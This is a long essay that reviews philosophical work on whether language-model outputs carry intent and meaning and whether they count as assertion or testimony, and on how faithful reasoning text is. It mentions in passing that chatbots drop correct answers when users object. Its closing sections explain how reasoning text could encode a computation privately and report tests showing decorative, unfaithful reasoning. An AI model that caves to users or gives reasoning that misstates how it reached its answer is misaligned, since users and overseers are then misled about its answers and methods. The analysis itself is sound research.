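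Andreas demonstrates this with a small network trained on 10,000 short documents from an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. No document named its author, but a probe could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one type of author, it produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

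He also cites a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 units still predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Setting that unit high or low made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can represent and use an author's point of view, but the point of view belongs to a simulated author. The encyclopedia network produces documents that contradict one another, and Andreas says the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with communicative intent.

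That seems right for a base model, but it is less clear for assistants. If *The Persona Selection Model* is right that post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, then the simulated author is nearly always the same. Whether we attribute an intention to the character or to the system then matters less for predicting what the system will do. The experiments also show something much simpler than an intention to inform. The unit in the review network represents the attitude the text should express, but there is no sign that it represents a reader to persuade.

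*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) separates two senses of "intent". Semantic intent means a system's words come from an internal representation of what they mean. Pragmatic intent means the system produces the words to achieve something.

Piantadosi and Hill base their case for semantic intent on a theory that a word's meaning comes largely from how its concept relates to others. A postage stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered, so a glass stamp or one bigger than a house would still be a stamp. They think models can learn such relations from text because human concepts shaped the text. They compare this with AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein structures. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

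If they are right, semantic intent belongs to the network itself, whichever character it is writing. But semantic intent isn't enough for communication. A teacher who makes up the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" to illustrate a preposition has semantic intent, but she isn't telling anybody about a cat.

The argument against communicative intent in AI systems is that they lack pragmatic intent. Piantadosi and Hill consider it "probable" that large models implicitly plan and weigh the consequences of what they output. The studies they cite show that models keep track of objects and situations through a text. A system would need to do this to plan what to tell someone, but also just to continue a story.

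### Whether people meet the standard

Another reply is that human speech may not work as Grice described either. Some philosophers argue that research on human language has refuted his account, and that without it there is no good reason to deny that language models have communicative intentions. Gvoždiak (2025) thinks that theories in Grice's tradition rely on assumptions about humans that don't suit predictive systems. He proposes studying chatbots as human-machine communication instead, which is more a reason to change the question than to conclude that chatbots intend to communicate.

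The same dispute exists about other primates. Battich contrasts a strong view, which denies that they can have communicative intentions, with a minimal view, which allows them a weaker form of Gricean communication. The chimpanzees that directed alarm calls at arriving friends could count as communicating in this weaker sense.

Lowering the standard removes one reason to deny that models have intentions, but it doesn't show that they have any. The case for chimpanzees rests on evidence that they were more likely to call when newcomers were unaware of the danger. A case for models would need comparable behavioral evidence.

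### Intentions as explanations of behaviour

Interpretationists, such as the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They don't look for intentions in the system's inner workings. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that such a hypothesis should make accurate predictions, cover many different circumstances, and be easy to use. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use, but it doesn't help predict when an apple will fall, because nobody can tell when an apple wants to fall except by watching it. "She wants coffee" predicts that she will buy some, that she will stop after a few cups, and that she may want more tomorrow.

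If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may output that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Nobody can practically predict these outputs from the model's billions of parameters, but they are easy to predict by assuming that the model believes what the user told it about Lu. Assuming beliefs can even work when a model makes something up. A model that invents a post at Harvard for Lu will probably also put Lu's office in Cambridge.

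The Lu example is about belief, and Lederman and Mahowald make a different argument about intention. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It produced "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, and the question is how a newly invented name could do so.

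A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because it traces back to someone who used the name for him. But nobody in the training data used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether some other person's intentions could explain the reference:

- **The raters in post-training.** They expect that a model without post-training could do the task about as well.
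- **The developers.** A team might have built the same model only to measure the probability of sentences, and the name would still seem to refer.
- **The user.** A random process could have generated the prompt by chance.
- **The reader.** If readers could supply the meaning, a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain would be speaking English.

On a standard theory, introducing a new name requires intending to use it for something. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the example is some evidence that models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models lack the right intentions and that their outputs therefore lack meaning.

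The argument depends on "Marion Starlight" really referring to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that it doesn't. Even if the argument succeeds, someone can intend to call Robespierre by a new name without intending to tell anyone anything, as when people invent nicknames in private diaries. Readers will also disagree about what kind of intention the argument establishes. Interpretationists think that having an intention is just a matter of behaving in ways that the intention explains well enough, whereas someone who thinks that intentions are inner causes of behaviour could accept the explanation only as a useful description.

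In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) adopts Dennett's approach but still concludes that chatbots don't intend to communicate. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It later answered, consistently, that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish thinks one could have predicted these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, though in another trial it answered Paris.

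But acting on a belief also requires a desire. On Dennett's approach, we infer a system's desires from its needs. People need to cooperate, so it makes sense that they want to inform and warn each other. A chatbot has no needs, so Frankish sees no reason to think it wants to inform anyone. Yet it also seems odd to credit a system with saying things if it has no aim in saying them.

Frankish compares a chatbot with a chess computer. We can predict the computer's moves by assuming that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys winning. A chatbot, he suggests, wants only to play "the chat game", in which the aim is to give responses that people would find cooperative. On this view, it answers "Berdychiv" because it believes that this is true and that a true answer is a good move. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many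 beliefs but only one goal.

If a chess computer can want to play chess without needing anything, a lack of needs can't by itself rule out a desire to inform. Frankish can reply that the chat game explains the same behaviour with fewer desires, which is fair for a system that only chats. But he sees people as more than players of the chat game because their words are connected to so much else that they do. An agent that recommends a train and then books it also does more than talk, so his conclusion may not extend to agents.

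### The Moore's paradox experiment

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd because asserting that it is raining implies that the speaker believes it. Zheng and colleagues used such sentences to test whether models understand what an assertion requires of a speaker.

The study tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with and without reasoning text. It gave each of 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", three endings: "but I don't believe that" (Moore's sentence), "but that's okay" and "but it isn't" (a contradiction). The models judged whether it made sense for a speaker to say each resulting sentence sincerely. Overall, they accepted "but that's okay" most often, Moore's sentence less often and the contradiction least often, as people do. With reasoning,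 the K2 and Gemma models still accepted Moore's sentence about half the time, while the Qwen models and Haiku rejected it. Rewording Moore's sentence generally didn't make models more likely to accept it, so they hadn't simply memorised one wording.

The researchers then changed the situation so that a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that." Robin is no longer asserting that the gate is closed, and the remark no longer sounds odd. The table shows how the average acceptance rate changed between the assertion and this classroom setting.

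| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +53 points | +40 points |
| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | +6 points | +15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 points | +10 points |

"It's my turn" isn't on the worksheet, so Robin is still asserting it. The large increase is therefore mostly specific to the sentence Robin reads aloud.

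To find out how the models reached these judgements, Zheng and colleagues gave them two tasks. In the speaker task, a model was given the true situation, Robin's evidence and her beliefs, and rated how likely she was to say each of four things. In the listener task, it was given what Robin had said and rated how likely each of 12 situations was. In the Rational Speech Act framework, a listener reasons about a speaker, so a model's listener ratings should be consistent with its speaker ratings.

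The models often gave inconsistent answers as speakers and as listeners. In one situation, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. As speakers, most of the Qwen models, the Gemma models and Haiku had her say that the gate was not closed, and they ruled out Moore's sentence. As listeners, the same models treated this as a situation in which she might say Moore's sentence. With reasoning, models accepted as listeners between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. Only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent throughout.

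Zheng and colleagues also examined 1,741 reasoning texts. When the prompt gave no background, 70% of the texts rejected Moore's sentence by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. None of the texts used Robin's evidence and belief to work out what she could assert. The researchers conclude that models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

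The mismatch between the two rating tasks is better evidence for this than the reasoning texts, which the researchers acknowledge may not reflect how the models reached their answers. But the conclusion still goes a little too far, because "sincere assertion implies belief" is a rule about speakers, even if the models reproduce it from their training. Zheng and colleagues also gave the two rating tasks only to models, so it isn't clear how consistent people would be.

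Every question in the experiment was about Robin, so the results don't show what models do as speakers. Sincere assertion doesn't require being able to explain Moore's paradox, and even a liar may be able to explain it perfectly. Learning about a model's own assertions would require comparing what it states with what it treats as true in other tasks.

### Evidence of an intention to inform

An intention to inform should show up in how a system adjusts to its audience. Suppose an agent has to make sure that Dana and Lee both know about a change of meeting room. If it intends to inform them, it should write only to whichever of them hasn't heard. If Lee gets the message and replies that she will see everyone on the second floor when the new room is on the fourth, the agent should correct her, and stop once she has it right. It might update the calendar instead of writing if that would work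 as well. The more its methods vary while the result stays the same, the stronger the evidence that it is aiming at that result.

One success would prove little, because the training data contain many considerate emails and the agent might be imitating them. It might also be following a simple rule, such as writing to anyone who wasn't on the original message. Researchers would need to test less familiar cases, such as Dana overhearing the news in a corridor or Lee receiving the message in a language she can't read. An agent that tracked what each of them knew would handle these cases correctly, unlike one that followed the simple rule.

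The tests would also have to distinguish an intention to inform people from an intention to please them. Chatbots often abandon a correct answer when a user objects, which is evidence against an intention to inform, at least in those conversations. Someone who wanted the user to know the answer would repeat it and perhaps explain how to check it.

Running the same tests with different personas would help to show whether the intention belongs to the model or to the character it plays. If a model adjusts to its readers as the Assistant but not as a careless clerk, the intention is better attributed to the Assistant. If a model playing a villain in a story regularly drops the role to correct users' mistakes, such as taking a fictional dose of medicine for real advice, its concern for what users believe doesn't depend on the character.

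Such a correction could also provide evidence of the hardest part of Grice's account to test, that the speaker relies on the audience recognising the intention. The model would give the user a reason to believe the correction and not the story by making clear that it is no longer playing a part. Researchers could check whether the model does this only when the user might otherwise miss the change, or whether it adds the same disclaimer every time.

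## Can an output inform without an intention to inform?

A traveller in a Leeds pub asks an assistant on her phone when the last train to York leaves tonight. The reply is "The last train to York leaves at 10:47." She stays for another drink, reaches the station at 10:40 and catches the train. Suppose nothing in the assistant intended to tell her anything. She still learned when the train left, but philosophers disagree about whether the reply meant anything, whether it was an assertion, and whether she could rely on it as she would on a guard's word.

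### Whether the reply means anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it means nothing. They argue from two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees a bat of the kind used in sports stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more natural reading.

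They extend the point to all words, because a mark on a page has meaning only through conventions, and the speaker's intention settles which conventions apply, such as whether "boot" means Canadian footwear or the back of a British car. The intention need not be conscious. Sita's thought about a flying mammal only has to explain why she says "bat". In the traveller's case, "York" could be the English city or the one in Pennsylvania, and 10:47 could be morning or evening. A guard would mean a particular city and time, but on this view nothing settles which ones the assistant's reply is about.

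Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. The program that cuts text into tokens does so for efficiency, without regard to meaning. A transformer can process proteins or brain scans as readily as sentences, and its training only teaches it which tokens to expect. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she thinks of the two places, remembers which subway line connects them and expresses what she remembers. They argue that a model has no memories of places, only statistics about tokens.

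Part of this argument doesn't fit how transformers work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but attention then adds information from the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models distinguish word senses internally, as they would need to do to tell "racket" the noise from "racket" the sports equipment. The experiment that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" is also hard to explain if a model stores nothing about places. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that such states amount to intentions, but they would need a different argument.

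Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain how the traveller learned anything from a meaningless reply. They compare the reply to a trail that an ant happens to leave in the sand in the shape of Sita's sentence. A passer-by automatically reads the trail as if a competent speaker of English had written it. They call the meaning a reader supplies through this pretence "ersatz meaning". Readers should choose the interpretation that is likely to teach them most, so the traveller takes the reply to be about the English York and this evening. If that interpretation matches the trains, she gains a true belief and possibly knowledge. But an ant's trail would give her no evidence about trains. Choosing a helpful interpretation explains how she forms a belief about tonight's train, but not why that belief is likely to be true, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave that question open.

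Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise. They hold that the reply has its ordinary English meaning, and they treat what the assistant means, if anything, as a separate question. They argue from cases where people's words don't match their intentions. A quiz contestant who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "rats" by mistake. The answer is false and loses the point, although the contestant never intended to talk about rats. In another case, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message, meant for his child, about a test at 4pm. If the nurse then tests a patient at 4pm, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

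Stone and Stojnić argue that the process that selects a word determines which word it is. When a person speaks, a concept activates entries in a mental store of words, related entries compete, and the most active one determines what the person says. An entry counts as the tennis word "racket" because of its history, which goes back through earlier speakers to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand. Language models learn words from text that is part of these histories, and the activation patterns behind a model's output, on their account, play the same role as the human entries. A wave that leaves the letters "York" in the sand has no such process behind it. Once a system has produced an English word, the conventions of English give the word its meaning, just as the rules of chess make a program's output a move.

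Many words also depend on context for their meaning, and Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language settle more of this than people suppose. They use the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find it odd and take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although the speaker obviously meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić infer that a rule links the pronoun to the name in the same position in the previous clause, whatever the speaker intends. A rule that links answers to questions could similarly make "10:47" mean 10:47 tonight, because the traveller asked about tonight. For "York", they would have to look at the internal states that selected the name, so their answer depends on what researchers find there.

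The example of Sita's bat doesn't show which of the two views is right. She selected the word for the animal, so Stone and Stojnić would also judge her statement false. Slips of the tongue are a better test because the speaker says a different word from the one they intended. People seem to judge slips by the word spoken, which supports Stone and Stojnić's view of what sentences mean.

The dispute makes little difference to the traveller. Suppose the last train had left at 9:47. Stone and Stojnić would say the reply was false, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say it was false on the reading she sensibly gave it. Either way she has missed her train, and an engineer testing the assistant's accuracy would mark the answer wrong. The views differ slightly if she instead misreads the reply, for example by taking "the last train from York" as "the last train to York". Stone and Stojnić can say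 that she misunderstood a true sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there was strictly nothing to misunderstand, but they can add that a competent speaker would not have used those words to mean what she took them to mean.

### Whether the reply is an assertion

A sentence can have a meaning without anyone asserting it, as when someone reads one aloud to test a microphone. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* describes an influential view that someone who asserts a proposition commits to its truth. For example, a guard who tells a traveller "10:47" can expect her to complain if he is wrong.

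Whether a model's output could be an assertion depends partly on how people use the model. The sentence about the 10:47 could come from the assistant in the pub, from a base model continuing a page from an old timetable, or from a drafting tool that a clerk at the rail company uses to answer the traveller's email.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have a descriptive function, which roughly means that their function is to be true or informative. The people who deal with the system must also be able to sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. The base model fails the first requirement because it was trained only to produce probable outputs. If the timetable is from 1987, the model should produce a 1987 departure time. An assistant may meet the first requirement if its developers trained it to give correct answers.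 Williams and Bayne add that people use chatbots because the outputs are informative often enough, which helps explain why chatbots continue to exist.

Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement has three conditions: people must keep track of the system's credibility, the system must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for it. A traveller who misses her train can trust the assistant less next time, and her complaint may influence how developers train the next version. But Butlin and Viebahn think that losing credibility can be bad for a system only if the system is conscious or cares about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

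They defend the third condition with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. Although people track its accuracy and it adjusts in response, it doesn't seem to assert that the room is cold.

Williams and Bayne think the thermometer seems this way because it lacks so many other abilities, such as explaining or defending a reading, or switching from stating facts to telling a story. They argue that assertion comes in degrees, as it appears to in children. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today has some of what an adult needs to assert that she went to the zoo. She partly understands the word and can respond to correction, but may not grasp much about her listener's beliefs. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and place chatbots in the same broad category, with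 a different mixture of abilities. For example, a chatbot may follow the norms of assertion more closely than a toddler but have a weaker grasp of words such as "red" that people connect with their senses.

The philosophers Green and Michel doubt that a speech act can happen in part or to some degree, and they compare asserting with promising and betting. Their objection is convincing for commitment, because if an output states a train time, either somebody has to answer for it or nobody does. It is less convincing for the abilities behind assertion, which children acquire a few at a time.

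Butlin and Viebahn could accept nearly everything that Williams and Bayne say about the assistant and still decline to call its reply an assertion. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the word "assertion". The assistant's individual features are more useful to the traveller than either label. Williams and Bayne count a chatbot's tendency to retract claims that turn out to be unsupported in its favour. But assistants also abandon correct answers when users object, so she would do better to ask where the time came from and then check the source than to ask "Are you sure?"

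### Answers on someone else's behalf

Even if the assistant can't assert anything itself, its reply might be somebody else's assertion. Nickel, who first proposed this, gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour. When she asks for it, the request is her father's. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department endorses the system's outputs in advance, so the fines are the department's acts. A rail company could likewise endorse whatever the assistant on its website tells travellers about trains.

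Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no such backer. Nobody at the company that built the traveller's assistant has a view about trains to York, and the company hasn't endorsed every answer the assistant might give.

They also repeat a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Some proxies only pass on words, like a person reading out a script, and make no assertion of their own. Others, like a press officer, decide what to say on somebody else's behalf. These proxies make assertions about what the other person thinks, so they need the same abilities as any other speaker. The rail company's assistant doesn't fit the first description well, because nobody at the company wrote its reply. If it fits the second, the original question of whether it has those abilities remains.

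The company can still take responsibility despite the dilemma. A company can compensate passengers for a misprint in its timetable without deciding whether the printer asserted anything. For the traveller, whether the company takes responsibility is a more practical matter than whether the assistant has the abilities of a speaker, because it determines whether she has anyone to complain to.

The drafting tool is a simpler case. If the clerk checks the draft and sends it, she asserts that the train leaves at 10:47, whatever produced the words. If she sends it without reading it, the traveller can still hold her to it, because it came under her name. But the traveller will probably assume, wrongly, that the clerk looked up the time. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, warns that generating text on a large scale can erode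 accountability and obscure who wrote something and why. Here the traveller knows who is accountable, but can't tell how reliable a message sent under the clerk's name is.

### Design and make-believe

Nobody has to approve each message on a departure board. Stone and Stojnić describe the usual explanation, which is that automatic signs get their meaning from their design. Engineers built the board to turn timetable data into words, so "York 10:47" means what they arranged for it to mean, even if none of them thought about that particular train. Similarly, the "you" in a bank's form letter can refer to a customer its designers never met.

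Stone and Stojnić don't think this explains chatbots, because a chatbot generally has no fixed set of data to put into words, and no engineer decided which words should express which facts. Their point applies most clearly to an assistant that answers from its training. If the assistant looks up the live timetable, "10:47" comes from a database, much as it does on the board. But the model still generates the sentence around it and could attach the right time to the wrong train. The traveller therefore has somewhat more reason to trust that 10:47 is in the timetable than that it belongs to the York train.

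Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers an explanation that needs neither a speaker nor a designer's intentions. Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, he thinks that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but he also thinks that people use them as props in a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. A prop doesn't have to be made for the purpose, so an actor can use a banana to stab Caesar if the audience is willing to imagine that it's a dagger.

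Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot so that they can find a real town. On Mallory's account, the traveller finds out about a real train, the 10:47, by imagining that somebody has told her about it. She needn't be confused about what she is talking to. Mallory makes the same point about Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA. Weizenbaum thought that the program had caused delusional thinking, but Mallory argues that she could imagine she was talking to a person while believing that ELIZA was a program.

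Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's make-believe account, chatbots and calculators don't differ deeply as speakers. They say a chatbot has more of what human speakers have, and isn't just a more convincing prop. Mallory could accept that a chatbot contains far richer representations than a calculator, because he separates what a network represents from what its text means. The account also doesn't explain why the traveller should trust the chatbot's answer. The boot is a good guide to where Crotone is because Italy really has that shape, and a chatbot is a good guide to trains only if its outputs about them are accurate. Mallory deliberately leaves this question to a separate theory, since some chatbots deserve more trust than others.

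The table applies the accounts to the sentence about the 10:47.

| Account | Base model continuing an old timetable | Assistant in the pub | Email that the clerk checks and sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | Not an assertion, because its job is only to be probable | Not an assertion, because the assistant has nothing to lose | The clerk's assertion |
| Williams and Bayne | Lacks much of what makes an assistant resemble an asserter | Proto-assertion | The clerk's assertion |
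| Proxy assertion | Nobody's assertion | An assertion only if some person or organisation stands behind it | The clerk's assertion |
| Design function | Continues the page, whether or not the time is right | Works like a departure board only so far as it passes on timetable data | The clerk decides what the email is for |
| Mallory | A possible prop | A prop that lets the traveller learn about a real train | The clerk's own words once she adopts them |

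All of these accounts can treat the checked email as the clerk's word. They differ most in what they call the assistant's reply, but if the traveller has to spend the night in Leeds, only the question of who is responsible for the reply affects what she can do about it. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, developers who wanted assistants that could make assertions would have to build systems that their own mistakes could harm, which is a large commitment for a service that gives train times.

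### Whether the reply is testimony

Testimony is an assertion that someone offers to others as a reason to believe it. If the reply isn't an assertion, it isn't testimony either, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this. The reply might still give someone a reason to believe its content.

Freiman and Miller argue that an output can inform without an intention to inform. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way from an airport loudspeaker whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement, so Freiman and Miller see no reason to count only the employee's as an assertion. They call the machine's version quasi-testimony. As Williams and Bayne report the definition, people must have designed the machine to produce something that comes across much as testimony does, and the output must meet a standard like the one for human testimony, such as being true. Automatic date stamps on photographs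 can qualify.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, explains the reasoning behind this view before arguing against it. The reasoning is that a sentence may pass on knowledge as long as some state carrying the information reliably causes it. If so, the state need not be a belief, and the system need not have decided to speak.

A reliable link requires the output to change when the facts it describes change. Suppose the rail company moved the last train from 10:47 to 10:17 last week. An assistant that reads the live timetable would now give the new time. One that relies on its training would still give 10:47, even if it had answered correctly for a year before the change. It would be like a stopped clock, though its failure would be harder to notice. The base model has no reliable link to tonight's trains, because its output depends on which page someone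 asked it to continue.

Almotahari thinks that a reliable link is not enough for assertion. He argues that in a successful assertion, the speaker cooperates by considering what the listener is trying to find out and acting accordingly. He calls this attitude discursive respect, and says that people who receive it in a shared activity ought to return it. You owe a friend an apology if you walk away while she is mid-sentence, but you owe a model nothing if you close the browser tab while it is generating a reply. He concludes that models don't have this respect for us, since otherwise we would owe it to them.

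That argument makes cooperation depend on whether anyone can wrong the assistant. But an assistant that can't suffer when the traveller is rude to it could still take account of her purpose, for instance by adding that the station is a fifteen-minute walk away. Almotahari would answer that this isn't cooperation in his sense. He allows, though, that models may pass on knowledge as clocks do, or as macaques do with their calls. He therefore agrees with Freiman and Miller that the traveller can learn the time of her train from the assistant, but disagrees with them about whether people ordinarily learn from one another this way.

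The disagreement does affect what the traveller needs to know beforehand. Almotahari points out that if you discover that a speaker didn't care about getting things right for you, you lose the usual justification for believing them. You can still learn from what they said if you have independent evidence that it was reliable. The traveller can presume that a guard is trying to help, but on Almotahari's view she needs evidence that the assistant is reliable, such as a good record on train times or a link to the timetable.

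*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that generated text lacks more than this. People who make an assertion stake some of their reputation on it. Others keep track of how often they are right about different subjects, question them about unclear points and trace their claims back to a source. For example, if Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, tracing may show that both heard it from Eve, which leaves one piece of evidence rather than two. According to the essay, nobody can do these things with a generated sentence, because it is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason".

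The point about sources also applies to the traveller. If three websites give 10:47 as the time of the last train, but three different models generated their text from the same old timetable, she has only one source, and it is outdated. Asking the models more questions may not reveal this, but a link to the timetable would.

One reader objected that GPT-5 could write code for a difficult task and correct its own mistakes, although the essay had denied that models run experiments or correct themselves. TsviBT replied that the essay meant investigations that create interesting new concepts. The objection succeeds against the broader claim, and the narrower claim doesn't affect the traveller, who doesn't need a new concept to find out whether the 10:47 is running.

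Another reader thought that the rule against passing off generated text as one's own needs no theory of what models are, since it would apply equally to somebody who hired a ghostwriter and didn't read the result closely. A third argued similarly that even if models have minds, generated text isn't the testimony of the person who posts it. These replies keep the essay's practical advice but drop its most disputed premise. They apply to the clerk who sends an email unread, because she has vouched for something she didn't check, but not to the traveller in the pub, who knows that she is reading a machine's output.

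The most useful reply compares two posts: a 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous mathematical conjecture, and a collection of Vietnam War veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a model turned out to have written both, the number would be as valuable as before because anyone could check it, but the accounts would be worthless because their value depended on somebody having witnessed the abuses.

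Expert opinion falls between these two cases. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who doesn't want to receive AI-written emails about philosophy. A reader can judge an argument on the page, but the fact that an expert wrote it is also some evidence that the view is worth considering. A busy reader loses this evidence if a model produced the text, even if every word is the same.

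A train time is much more like the number, because the traveller can check it against the departure board. Suppose the reply had been "I've just checked the live departures, and the last train to York leaves at 10:47." The opening words describe a lookup, and they give her a reason to trust the time only if it took place. A record of the lookup would show whether it did. Without one, those words are as weak as ChatGPT's assurance that it was reading Guinzburg's essays.

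## Reasoning text as working state or as explanation

Besides a record of the lookup, the traveller might want to see the text that the assistant, like many others now, generated before its reply. The text might begin by restating that the user wants the last train to York, then list several possible times, include a doubt or two and end with 10:47 as the answer. It reads like somebody thinking aloud. If it reflects how the model reached its answer, it could show her whether the time came from a timetable or from a guess.

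This reasoning text is also the clearest case of words that may not be addressed to anyone. Developers often reward only the answer that follows it, so an incomprehensible passage gets the same reward as a clear one if the answer is right. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare reasoning models with the cooperative speakers described in Grice's later work, who are relevant, say what they have evidence for, say neither too much nor too little, and speak clearly. Rewarding right answers encourages relevance and accuracy, but not brevity, clarity or stating a conclusion as soon as the model reaches it. Boppana and colleagues add that real training is more complicated. DeepSeek, for example, trained its model R1 with a compound reward, parts of which may have favoured readable text.

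### How tokens carry a computation

If the text isn't addressed to a reader, it needs some other job. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, propose that its job is to hold the state of a computation, meaning whatever a process must keep in order to continue. Write S₀ for the user's input and M for one run of the model, which produces one token. Each cycle is then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

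where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. (M includes a random draw, which Levy and colleagues handle by counting the random seed as part of the input.) Nothing passes from one cycle to the next except the sequence S. In practice programs store some activations to save time, but the model could rebuild them exactly from the tokens.

The tokens matter because each run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. If a problem needs more, the model must spread the work over several runs, each of which can use the tokens from earlier runs.

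Levy and colleagues compare producing reasoning text to solving a problem on a whiteboard while your memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write down intermediate results. You might also do several sums in your head and write only the last result, or use abbreviations that mean something only to you, so someone else could easily misread the board. Ordinary notes are different, because the person who makes them also remembers things that aren't in the notes.

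The analogy is inexact because you come back to only the words on the board, while the model also has the calculations it made at earlier tokens, which it stores or rebuilds. It can therefore use earlier work that the words don't express.

### Catalan numbers, plain and coded

The Catalan numbers answer many counting questions, such as how many ways there are to arrange a given number of pairs of brackets so that each one closes properly. They start with C₀ = 1, and each later number comes from all the earlier ones:

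Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

Levy and colleagues imagine a program that reads the numbers in a sequence so far, computes the next one and adds it to the list. When asked for the sixth number, it writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It calculates the last number as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42.

The program needs the first five numbers to reach 42, but they aren't an explanation of how it got there, because the list leaves out the multiplications. A different program could have multiplied 14 by 3, using a known shortcut for this sequence, and left the same list. Levy and colleagues also imagine a program that works out two numbers at a time and writes only the second, which would leave 1, 5, 42. A reader who took any of these lists for the whole computation would wrongly assume that the text is complete.

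In their other version, the program writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from every number on the list, does the usual calculation and adds 10 to the result. At the end it subtracts 10 once more and reports 42. The answer is right, but a reader might conclude from the list that the program wasn't computing Catalan numbers. That reader would be wrong to assume that the symbols have their usual meaning in the program. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise have a function in a model other than expressing second thoughts.

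The coded list proves that a private code would work. It doesn't show that any language model uses one, and finding out takes experiments.

### Faithfulness and its tests

Reasoning text is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from validity, which is whether the steps are correct. If a model copies an answer from a hint and then writes a correct proof of it, the proof is valid but unfaithful. A text that records the mistake that led to a wrong answer is faithful but invalid. Fluent explanations easily persuade readers, and checking the steps of a proof tests only its validity.

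One test of faithfulness is to edit the reasoning text. If the model depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way. Saffarini, in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, tried this on eleven frontier models by introducing wrong arithmetic, reversing logic, swapping facts and deleting steps. In roughly a fifth of trials the answer stayed the same, although the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked.

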